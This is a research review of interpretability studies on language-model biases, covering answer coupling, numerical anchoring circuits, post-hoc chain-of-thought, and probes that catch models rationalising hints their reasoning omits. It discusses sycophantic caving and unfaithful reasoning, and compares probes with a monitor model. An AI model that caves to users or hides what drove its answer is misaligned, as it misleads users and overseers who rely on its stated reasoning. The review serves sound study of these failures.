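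The system prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Armstrong replaced the survey role with that of a helpful assistant, the share of positively coupled pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81%. The role seems to matter more than the answer words, because the share was only 18% when the model kept the survey role but answered True or False. The heads' contributions also changed, with a correlation of −0.31 between the two prompts, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 in five other models. Under the assistant role, the ten heads that were strongest under the survey role opposed the coupling, reproducing −70% of it.

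Armstrong concludes that the model reads its earlier answer with the opposite sign. The cosines between the questions' commitment directions still predicted the coupling under the assistant prompt (0.60), but they don't rule out a change in how the model records that answer. The cosines would stay the same if the assistant prompt reversed every commitment direction, and a head's measured contribution would reverse if the information it picked up did. Comparing g under the two prompts would show whether the reading or the recording changed.

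Percentages of positive pairs also count tiny and large shifts equally. A rise in log-odds from 5 to 7 moves a probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. In a pilot with this Qwen model, Kang found nearly deterministic answers for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when the model answered as a survey respondent. Kang therefore warns against treating such probabilities as the spread of opinion in a survey. In Armstrong's data, the models gave the follow-up answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of pairs. Removing g worked equally well at every level of confidence, but the cosines predicted coupling less well where that probability was below 90% (0.53, against 0.75 above 99%).

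### Is this the earlier-answer direction?

Armstrong's conversations and the earlier-answer cue both put an answer in the model's own turn. But the directions computed from them compare different things.

| | Earlier-answer direction | Commitment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Next question | The same question | A different question about the same entity |
| Comparison | Prompts on which the model caved or resisted | One prompt with Yes or No inserted |
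| Position | Last token before the new answer | The inserted answer |
| Layers | All layers joined | One layer at a time |

Gupta and colleagues' July direction partly reflects differences between questions. Those differences cancel in the commitment direction, because the same question appears on both sides of the comparison. The two directions might therefore be perpendicular even if one mechanism produced both effects.

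*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a single token in a yes/no question combines the verdict, the answer word and the option's printed position. This complicates the interpretation of commitment directions. Armstrong averaged over both printed orders, which deals with position. But Yes is still both a word and a verdict, and every commitment direction starts out as the same difference between the embeddings of Yes and No, so some of what the directions share across questions follows from the design. An inserted "B" carries no such general verdict. Removing the direction found with Yes and No from conversations that use True and False would show how much that direction depends on the words.

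No published study appears to have measured the cosine between the commitment and earlier-answer directions, although both studies include tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could insert a wrong answer to a yes/no question, then ask the same question again or a related one. If removing g stopped the model from repeating the wrong answer and also removed the coupling, the two effects would share at least part of their path.

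### Does it matter whose answer it is?

The name "commitment" implies that the model treats the inserted answer as its own. Armstrong's experiments don't test this, because none of them presents the answer as someone else's.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested more directly whether a model favors an answer because it is its own. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it either advice supposedly from another model or no advice, and asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when they hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when they showed it. The effect did not appear when they attributed the displayed answer to another model.

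*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports a less clear result. Without an earlier turn, misleading advice turned 28% to 40% of correct answers into wrong ones. Replaying the model's correct reasoning and answer as its previous turn reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 percentage points when the advice included no reasons and by 16.3 points when it did. Quoting the same material reduced the effect by a similar amount. The experiment could have missed a five-point difference between replaying and quoting, which also differed in format.

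The studies may disagree because they differ in whether they showed the model reasoning or only an answer letter. Reasoning can persuade a model regardless of who wrote it, but a letter alone gives it little information except its source. Armstrong inserted a single word, which is closer to the letter experiment, where ownership mattered. Changing the chess conversation so that the user reports that another respondent answered Yes would show whether the coupling depends on ownership.

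### Inserted answers and short surveys

Inserting answers makes the comparison exact, but the model would hardly ever give many of those answers itself. The models were at least 99% sure of their standalone answers about two thirds of the time. Every question appears equally often as first question and as follow-up, so in the same share of cases either the inserted Yes or the inserted No had a probability of 1% or less. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own generations after post-training, and tests whether they can detect text that researchers have written into their replies. An answer the model generated itself might therefore affect its next answer differently from an inserted one.

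*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) studies longer conversations in which the user supplies the evidence over several turns and the model replies along the way. Here too, the model's earlier replies can influence its final answer, even after it has all the evidence. Blocking attention to the parts where the model had committed to an answer helped selectively when that answer was wrong. This makes it less likely that the pull of an earlier answer is limited to one-word surveys, but it doesn't show that a commitment direction carries it.

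Armstrong's questions can only be answered Yes or No, and many are about opinions. An answer such as "somewhat", or a number on a scale, might not move the activations along the same direction. The survey role could also strengthen or reverse the coupling, as it does in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Factual questions in an ordinary assistant conversation, with answers the model generated itself, would better match the situations where an early mistake affects later answers.

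## Irrelevant numbers as anchors

A model's estimate of the Moon's orbit can rise when the prompt mentions a slot machine that stopped on 49, even though nobody has suggested 49 as the answer. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiments found a similar effect in people. Three studies have tried to locate this effect in models, one in the connections between components, one in the layers and one in the text of the prompt.

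### Turning an estimate into nine options

People in anchoring experiments usually come up with their own number. Owusu and colleagues needed fixed answers whose scores they could compare, so they gave each question nine options that spanned a low and a high anchor. For the question about the Moon, the anchors were 15 and 49 days and the correct answer was 27. They shuffled the letters A to I between trials and averaged the probabilities by value, which largely cancels any preference for a letter. The control prompt keeps the slot machine but replaces the number with a string of X's of the same token length.

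The effect depends on the number of options. With nine options, the low and high anchors both moved the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the expected direction on 66% of questions. This fell to 24% with four options and 2% with two. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 58%, 36% and 38%. The four-option questions common in research on suggested answers are therefore poorly suited to detecting numerical anchoring.

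To trace the effect, the researchers used the correct option's lead over the anchor's option:

m = score(correct value) − score(anchor value)

Suppose 27 scores 5 and 49 scores 2 in the control prompt, but they score 4.5 and 3 after the slot machine stops on 49. The model still answers 27, but its lead falls from 3 to 1.5. The measure m therefore detects a pull too weak to change the answer, which a caving rate would miss. However, it doesn't account for the other seven options. If the anchor moved probability from option 20 to option 38 and left the scores of 27 and 49 alone, the average estimate would rise while m stayed the same. Owusu and colleagues checked that m tracks the shift in the average on their questions.

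### Scoring connections instead of components

An *edge* is the connection through which one component's output enters another component's input. Owusu and colleagues scored edges with a method called EAP-IG, which estimates how much m would change if a single edge carried its value from the other prompt. In simplified form,

score(u → v) = (output of u with the anchor − output of u without it) · g(v)

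where g(v) is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with the input of v, averaged over several points between the two prompts. If the anchor changes a head's output by (2, −1) and the gradient at a later component is (−0.5, 0.3), the score is −1.3. The edge lowers the correct option's lead by about 1.3.

A set of high-scoring edges forms a *circuit*. Its *faithfulness* is the share of the full model's effect that remains when only those edges keep their normal values and all others carry values from the other prompt. Edge circuits recovered more of the anchor signal than sets of whole components did. Their faithfulness, averaged over circuits of many sizes, was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random edges.

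A likely reason is that one component can have opposite effects through different connections. To a first approximation, a component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If the head in the example also has an edge that scores +1.2, its total is only −0.1, so a ranking of components would miss it. Selecting a whole component also keeps all of its output, including signals unrelated to the anchor.

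These circuits are small only relative to the number of possible edges. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.59 million edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. This way of counting reproduces the paper's percentages for each type of edge. The top 5% is about 80,000 edges, an average of about 75 per head or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The faithfulness scores are therefore no evidence that a few heads account for numerical anchoring.

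The same count helps in judging which components matter. The table covers high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of edge | Share of all edges | Share of the top 5% | Proportion of this type in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to attention | 95.7% | 78.8% | 4% |
| Attention to MLP | 1.1% | 7.3% | 34% |
| MLP to attention | 3.0% | 12.5% | 21% |
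| MLP to MLP | 0.03% | 0.5% | about 80% |

Owusu and colleagues infer that MLPs contribute mainly through their links with attention, because few of the selected edges connect two MLPs. But Llama has only 496 such edges, and about 400 of them made the top 5%. A single edge between MLPs would be expected to have a larger effect, since an MLP is a whole layer and a head is only a fraction of one. Even so, the low share of MLP-to-MLP edges among those selected is weak evidence against a path from MLP to MLP.

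### Differences between anchors, models and training stages

Within a model, low and high anchors share 66% to 71% of their top edges. A base model and its tuned version share almost as many (64% to 66%), but their small circuits are less interchangeable. The next table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges, first for low anchors and then for high anchors.

| Model | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from its base or tuned counterpart |
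|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.29 / 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.89 / 1.07 | 1.74 / 0.46 | 1.86 / 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.57 |

In the base models, a circuit found with one anchor works about as well for the other, which supports a shared path for low and high numbers. Results are less consistent in the tuned models. A score of 1.74 means the circuit's effect is 74% larger than the full model's, so the circuit reproduces the model poorly. In tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit reproduces the low-anchor effect twice as well as the low-anchor circuit does, which suggests that the ranking of edges is noisy at this size. Averaged over all sizes, transfer is much more consistent, at 0.93 to 0.98 between anchors and 0.90 to 0.99 between training stages.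 Tuning seems to change which edges matter most without creating a new path.

The edge scores are concentrated in earlier layers in the Llama family but spread over the middle and later layers in the Qwen family. The method may account for part of Llama's early concentration, because the researchers summed the scores by the layer where each edge starts, and earlier components have more later components to connect to. Even if every edge had the same score, the average starting point would be about a third of the way through the network. The method favors early layers in Qwen too, so it is a less likely explanation for Qwen's later scores.

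### What early layers mean at the anchor's own tokens

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, reported that anchoring acts mainly in shallow layers. They wrote 60 questions that begin with a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and 40 that follow an irrelevant number. The models answered in their own words. By the researchers' criteria, irrelevant numbers anchored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 29% of questions, and comparisons did so on 38%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 13% and 37%.

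A question counts as showing anchoring by an irrelevant number if a t-test finds a difference between the answers with and without the number, and the average relative change, regardless of sign, exceeds 0.2. A consistent shift away from the anchor would therefore count as anchoring. Ordinary variation can also produce a change this large, since a model that answers 8 or 12 at random would average 0.21 between two unrelated samples, but the t-test guards against pure noise.

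For the internal analysis, Huang, Bie and colleagues took ten questions on which Llama had been anchored, four of them with irrelevant numbers. They added noise to the embeddings of selected tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. Then they restored one token's original activation in one layer and measured

R = D(P, P_noise) − D(P, P_restored)

where P is the original distribution of the next token and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far another distribution departs from it. A high R means that the restored activation repairs much of the damage. Restoring the irrelevant number helped somewhat in the early layers and rarely in the later ones, and it helped less than restoring the question's subject.

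This shows when the number's own tokens stop affecting the answer, which can be many layers before the anchor's effect ends. Suppose attention heads in layer 10 carry the influence of "49" to the last token. Restoring "49" in layer 5 then repairs the answer, but restoring it in layer 15 does nothing because those heads have already run. The last token could still carry the influence through every remaining layer. The published results average the last token with other unmarked tokens, which would dilute a strong effect there.

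The two studies don't conflict. Owusu and colleagues' edges cover all token positions together, and both groups found more activity in the earlier layers of the one model they both tested. The later-layer activity that Owusu and colleagues reported was in Qwen, which Huang, Bie and colleagues didn't trace. A patching experiment in Qwen that reported the anchor token and the last token separately would show whether the number's influence leaves its own tokens at later layers in that model, or only acts at later layers at the end of the prompt.

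### Attributing the shift to a piece of text

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied which part of the prompt changes the output and made no claim about layers or heads. The prompts follow the 1974 experiment. A spinner stops at 10 or 65, the model reads a question about whether some percentage is higher or lower than that number, and then it guesses the percentage. The number appears twice, the second time as a standard of comparison.

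Six small models scored every possible answer from 0% to 100%. In 58 of 60 comparisons, the higher anchor raised the average answer. Llama-2-7B often seemed to repeat the anchor. After an anchor of 65, its average was between 61.5 and 65.8 on all five questions. On one of them, averages of 100 randomly drawn answers would mostly fall between 63.3 and 65.0. Gemma-2B averaged 51 to 55 after the same anchor, and its answers were much more spread out.

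To measure the contribution of the anchor, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four fields (scene, comparison, question and anchor number) and used the Banzhaf value. For an answer i it is

β(i) = (1/8) Σ [log P(i | S and anchor) − log P(i | S)]

where S runs over the eight possible combinations of the other three fields. This is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the number is added. The study then averages β over all 101 answers and compares the high anchor with the low one.

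That last average explains why the attribution often disagreed with the behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, the average answer rose in all ten comparisons while the attribution fell in eight. Across all six models, the two had opposite signs in 20 of 60 cases. Suppose there are only three answers, 10, 40 and 65, and a high anchor changes their log-probabilities by −1, 0 and +1. The estimate rises, but the average contribution is zero. If the anchor instead adds 1 to all three, the average contribution is 1 and the estimate doesn't move. The attribution measures whether the number makes percentages more likely in general, so it isn't evidence for or against a pull towards high or low answers. Weighting each β by the answer's distance from the middle of the scale would come closer to measuring that pull.

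### Would a suggested answer use the same path?

No published study appears to have tested transfer between a numerical anchor and a suggested option. All six cue types that Gupta and colleagues studied in October point to an option, and none is an irrelevant number. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues applied directions from one family of biases to the others, but random directions worked about as well, so the results provide little evidence on whether the families share a mechanism.

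If the heads shared by the four cues also carried the effect of numerical anchors, patching heads chosen on suggested answers should restore the correct value's lead after an irrelevant number. In the available figures, greater susceptibility to irrelevant numbers doesn't go with more caving, which is some evidence against shared heads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds far more strongly to irrelevant numbers than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, yet in July it caved less often to both suggestions and earlier answers. Tuning also lowered Qwen's caving in plain text, while its shifts after low and high anchors grew from 11% and 13% of the range to 14% and 20%. This doesn't rule out shared heads, because the questions differed and caving also depends on how far the correct option leads beforehand.

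Behaviour can also depend on whether somebody endorses the number. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), irrelevant hints had no significant effect, but the models closely followed predictions attributed to experts, which are suggested answers in numerical form. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found anchoring in the same direction as in humans in all seven models. All seven also showed the opposite of the human pattern for escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with an earlier decision that is failing, but this evidence is weak because there were only five test items. A general pull towards whatever came earlier in the prompt would not predict this difference between the two biases.

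The mechanisms could also overlap in a simpler way. In Owusu and colleagues' questions, the slot machine's number is also one of the options, so heads that copy options might pick it out because the prompt mentioned it. Copying would favour 49 itself, whereas a shifted estimate should also favour nearby values such as 45. Removing the anchor's exact value from the options would separate the two effects. The researchers would then have to measure the average answer, because m can only be calculated when an option matches the anchor.

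A transfer test could attribute the same number to a slot machine, a user or a reliable source, both when the number is among the answer options and when it isn't. The reliable source is needed because any mechanism shared by suggested answers and irrelevant numbers may also handle legitimate evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that an intervention against sycophancy also weakened corrections from reliable sources. If patching the suggestion heads reduced the slot machine's effect only when its number was an option, the shared mechanism would probably be copying. If patching also reduced the effect when the number wasn't an option, and left the reliable source's influence intact, suggested answers and irrelevant numbers would share a mechanism more specific to bias.

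## Answers fixed before the reasoning is written

A model that writes out its reasoning may work out the answer as it writes, or it may have settled on the answer beforehand, which makes the reasoning post hoc. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting the reasoning off partway and asking the model for an answer. If that answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning probably made no difference.

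Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, according to the same paper. Someone who sees at a glance that 49 isn't prime can then give the true reason, that it equals 7 × 7. So evidence that an answer came first doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is misleading.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the answer in the model's activations, whereas cutting the text short tests only what a model writes. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man talking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The others ask whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement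 fits a short logical description. Every prompt contains four worked examples with reasoning and ends with "Let's think step by step:".

The researchers recorded the residual stream at that last colon and computed a difference of means:

w = mean activation before a final "yes" − mean activation before a final "no"

They computed w from 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. They also shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so w can't simply represent a letter, the way the steering directions that Gao and colleagues examined did.

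The table shows averages over the five models, except for the AUROC, which is shown as a range. The last two columns come from 50 correct answers per model and task. For these, the researchers either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed: reasoning removed | Answers changed: misleading reasoning |
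|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% / 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86% / 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 72% / 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% / 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |

The probe seems to predict the model's own answer and not just the correct one. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.99. A probe that predicted only the correct answer would have scored much lower, unless most of the model's errors were replies without a readable answer.

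The probes did worst on logical deduction, which is expected if the models work out those answers while they write. But individual models don't fit this pattern. On logical deduction, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 percentage points, yet its probe had the highest AUROC of the five (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its probe had the lowest (0.69). A probe can therefore predict an answer that the model often fails to give without reasoning. Perhaps the probe detects features of the question that make one answer likely before the model has worked it out.

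An answer that can be predicted before the reasoning is written can also still change. On anachronisms, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly and removing the reasoning changed few answers, but misleading reasoning overturned about two thirds of the answers. In the current version of their paper, Cox and colleagues interpret this as an early answer that remains open to revision. The misleading reasoning also appeared to be the model's own text, like the fabricated reply in the earlier-answer cue, so some of these changes may reflect the same pull.

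### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered the model towards the wrong answer. They added a multiple of w to the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt. As a control, they used a new random vector for each question, perpendicular to w and of the same length.

In the March version of the paper, steering flipped over 50% of answers. This figure means little by itself, because a model reduced to guessing would also flip about half of its yes/no answers, and the random directions did level off at around 50%. The current version shows flip rates only as curves for each model and task. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random control in every case, and the gap was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where random directions had less effect. A stricter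 control would steer the sport questions along the direction for anachronisms, which is just as structured but concerns a different judgement.

Cox and colleagues describe two ways the steered models' reasoning went wrong. In *confabulation*, the conclusion follows from an invented premise. In one logic question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. Steered towards accepting the statement that Ada finished first, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had won. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In another question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. Gemma 2 2B repeated this correctly, then judged the statement that limes were the cheapest to be implausible.

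Cox and colleagues use these failures to argue against two other explanations of the flips. Confabulation suggests that steering has not simply broken the model's ability to reason, because the model has to produce false statements that fit the wrong answer. Non-entailment suggests that steering doesn't change the answer only by changing the reasoning, because the answer changes while the reasoning stays correct.

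Both arguments have a weakness. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. Having both faults at once looks more like general disruption than like a defence of a chosen answer. When GPT-5-mini sorted the sample again, 82% of the labels stayed the same. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "implausible" in the question about limes. The current version of the paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether steering changes an early commitment. Steering only at the colon, or stopping just before the final answer, would separate a change in the early commitment from a direct effect on the final answer.

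It isn't clear that w represents a verdict. The words that best matched the directions included general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, among many unrelated fragments. The model may first represent the sentence as odd in some way, and this representation may then influence both the reasoning and the answer.

The results may also not extend to models trained to reason at length. The researchers tested one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 for anachronisms, but on the other tasks it was considerably lower than that of the instruction-tuned models. Steering flipped hardly more answers than the control did.

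### A belief about each option

A single direction is enough to represent the answer to a yes/no question, but a model could assess each option of a multiple-choice question separately. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning*, a paper from an ICML 2026 machine-learning workshop, reports a "correctness direction" in three model families, found at the last few tokens of each option and at the delimiter after it. Steering along this direction at a chosen option makes the model write invented reasoning in favour of that option. The researchers found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

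This can't be the whole mechanism. The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a mark on an option can depend only on that option and the text before it, which is not always enough to identify the right answer. For example, if the task is to pick the largest of four numbers, the text up to the first number doesn't determine whether that number is right, so a later step has to compare the options.

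The decision heads that Sun and colleagues studied could perform such a step. They attend most to the option whose tokens have the highest value of a particular feature. If that feature turned out to be closely aligned with the correctness direction, a model's early belief and a persuasive passage would influence the answer through the same values at the option tokens.

### A hint that the reasoning leaves out

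None of the experiments above adds a cue. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints and studied cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The three kinds of hint were a statement that an expert favours an option, a fabricated earlier answer that the user asks the model to explain, and a tag in the prompt's formatting that marks an option as correct.

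The label for each response depends on the model's answers with and without the hint. The last two columns use the question about the Moon's orbit, where the options include 27 days (B) and 49 days (D).

| Label | What happens | Hint | Answer without → with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | The model switches to the hinted option | D | B → D |
| Resistant | The model keeps an answer that differs from the hint | D | B → B |
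| Aligned | The model chooses the hinted option either way | B | B → B |

Motivated reasoning is broader than caving because it includes cases where the original answer was wrong and the hint was right. Among the hints, fabricated earlier answers produced the most motivated responses and formatting tags produced the fewest. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that earlier answers influenced models more than suggestions did when the models answered with a single letter. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems.

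The researchers trained probes to recognise motivated responses. They removed responses containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but did not filter the group with fabricated earlier answers this way, so some of the reasoning in that group may refer openly to the earlier answer.

Their probes classify a new activation by its distance from labelled examples, and training determines which dimensions count most in that distance. This makes the probes more flexible than a difference of means, but they provide no single direction to compare with a bias direction by cosine similarity.

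Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. The researchers also compared the probes with a monitor at telling motivated responses from aligned ones. The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which was given the full prompt, reasoning and answer and asked whether the original model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor, even though the monitor had access to all the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better, by a wide margin in Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one in Llama. In one case, a formatting tag switched Qwen's answer to a science question from A to B. The monitor missed this, but the probe scored the response 0.954.

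The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and the monitor was given only a description of the task. A larger monitor, or one trained on the same examples, might perform as well as the probes.

The probes could also succeed without detecting rationalisation. The researchers hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without a hint. An aligned hint matches that answer, so it is correct 70% of the time. Of all the other hints, only 10% are correct, and if the model follows them all equally often, the same is true of motivated responses. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was wrong would then reach an AUROC of

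0.9 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.80

The paper doesn't include this calculation. How the probe succeeds may not matter to someone who only wants to flag suspicious answers. But the result would be stronger evidence of a distinct internal state if it held when every hint pointed to a wrong option.

The researchers also found that in Qwen, after an expert's hint on an MMLU question, a probe at layer 20 could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. One explanation is that the model attends to the hint again when it is about to answer. However, the probe could also easily identify the hinted option at the end when the model didn't choose it, so the late rise doesn't show that the hint determined the answer.

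### Answers that form during the reasoning

The clearest evidence against answers being fixed before the reasoning is written comes from controlled arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model has to find that B is 5 before it can find that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 with different sums for testing.

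All nine models solved the problems almost perfectly with reasoning. But before the reasoning began, even the best probe identified the value of A in only 18% to 26% of two-step problems, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten digits at random. The intermediate value B was easier to identify, at 29% to 67%. During the reasoning, probe accuracy rose to at least 93% for both. Probes could first identify A reliably in the last equation, where the model writes its answer.

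To check that the models use these values, Kudo and colleagues replaced activations with those from a different problem. The final answer could change when they replaced activations in the reasoning, especially in the last steps, but not when they replaced activations in the original problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes never reliably found the value of a variable that the answer didn't depend on, so that model apparently doesn't calculate every value it could.

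These results are consistent with those of Cox and colleagues, whose probes were weakest on logical deduction. Kudo and colleagues chose problems that need reasoning, and their worked examples prescribed the steps. They also did not examine whether a model's state before the reasoning influences what it writes. Together, the studies suggest that models often have an answer early when they can recognise it, and form it later when they have to derive it.

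The October study by Gupta and colleagues shows that this difference affects how a model responds to cues. They added "I think the answer is X" to arithmetic and knowledge questions and had Tulu-3-8B answer either directly or after reasoning. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly both ways without the cue. The table shows how often the model caved to the cue at each of the last two training stages.

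| Questions | Training stage | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Direct preference optimization | 79% | 19% |
| Arithmetic | Reinforcement learning | 90% | 1% |
| Arithmetic | Both | 84% | 10% |
| Knowledge | Direct preference optimization | 88% | 63% |
| Knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 96% | 65% |
| Knowledge | Both | 92% | 64% |

Reasoning eliminated most cases of models giving in to the user's answer on arithmetic, but less than a third on knowledge questions. A model can recalculate a sum step by step whatever the user believes, but it has to recall a fact, and its written reasoning may just list points for the user's answer. The researchers searched 109 knowledge responses in which Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models had given in, and found none that mentioned the user's suggestion.

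Training may account for some of the difference. Tulu's final training stage rewards correct answers to problems such as sums. After that stage, Tulu followed the cue more often on arithmetic when it answered directly, but almost never when it reasoned first. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of cue, so it doesn't show whether reasoning protects arithmetic answers equally well against a fabricated earlier answer presented as the model's own.

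### Is an early answer the same state as a bias direction?

The July study describes one direct comparison, from an unpublished pilot. Gupta and colleagues found that the directions were weaker when models reasoned, and largely perpendicular to those for single-letter answers. They give no figures and don't say at which token they measured the directions.

The pilot is a good reason not to assume that the single-letter directions apply to models that reason. It is only weak evidence that reasoning involves a different mechanism, because noise alone can make a weak direction look perpendicular to another. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, noise would reduce the expected cosine of two identical directions from 1 to 0.3.

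The token position alone could also make the directions differ, even if the model represented the cue in the same way. In the single-letter test, the model is about to write its answer, so the activations contain the choice of a letter. Just before the reasoning, it is about to write an ordinary word. Reasoning also changes the questions on which the model gives in to the cue, and therefore which prompts go into each group.

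Comparing a bias direction with the early-answer direction w would also be inconclusive. Suppose the activation before the reasoning is w when a model is heading for "yes" and −w when it is heading for "no". If half of the caved prompts and half of the resisted prompts have a cue for "yes", and the rest have a cue for "no", the average activation in each group is zero. The bias direction is the difference between these averages, so it would be perpendicular to w because of how the researchers computed it, even though w determined every answer.

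A more informative test would compute w on questions without a cue and then apply it to the same questions with one. Consider the prompts where the model later switched to the cued answer. If the projection already favoured that answer before the reasoning, the cue would have changed the early answer. If it still favoured the original answer, the model would have switched while writing the reasoning. Running this test with both suggestions and fabricated earlier answers would show whether the two cues take effect at the same stage.

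A hint also leaves part of the model's own assessment unchanged. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's prompts, the expert's hint and the fabricated answer both come after the options, so they can't change any belief recorded at the options. A model that switches from B to D may therefore still have a belief favouring B recorded there while it argues for D.

In Cox and colleagues' experiments without steering, a model that reasons post hoc keeps its own early answer, which is often correct, and the reasoning may do no harm. A model that rationalises a hint also reasons post hoc, but it replaces the answer it would otherwise have reached with one from the prompt and justifies that instead. Researchers who use a probe to find an answer before the reasoning can't distinguish these cases unless they also know what the model would have answered without the hint.

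## What the findings imply for correcting the biases

Replacing the outputs of eight attention heads undid most of the cases where Llama caved to the cue, but this isn't a practical remedy because the replacement values come from the same prompt without the cue. Anyone who has that prompt can just use the model's answer to it. A usable correction has to work on the cued prompt alone, and researchers have tried five kinds.

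| Intervention | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The residual stream, by a fixed step | A direction for the bias |
| Ablation | The activation's value along a direction | A direction and a normal value for it |
| Attention scaling | How strongly the model attends to the cue | The position of the cue |
| Editing heads | What a few heads attend to | Training questions with known answers |
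| Consistency training | The model's weights | Prompts with and without cues |

### Choosing how hard to steer

A push along a bias direction corrects few answers if it is weak and makes right answers wrong if it is strong. In July, Gupta and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 8. For each model, they kept the strength that corrected the most answers where the model had given in to a bias, provided that at least 90% of the answers where it had resisted stayed correct, averaged over the biases.

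| Model | Strength | Caved answers recovered | Resisted answers still correct | Recovery compared with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4.3 times |
| OLMo-2 | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% | 9.9 times |
| Gemma | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% | 13 times |
| Mistral | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% | 8.9 times |
| Llama | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% | 31 times |

The strengths aren't comparable between models because their activations differ in size. Gemma's best strength was the highest one tried, so a higher one might recover more. Llama and Mistral did best at the lowest strength, presumably because the next one up, 0.25, spoiled too many answers. A value between the two might have worked better.

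Recovery was about 15% to 20% for suggested answers, earlier answers and Distractor Fact, and about 7% to 13% for Wrong Few-Shot and Wrong Argument.

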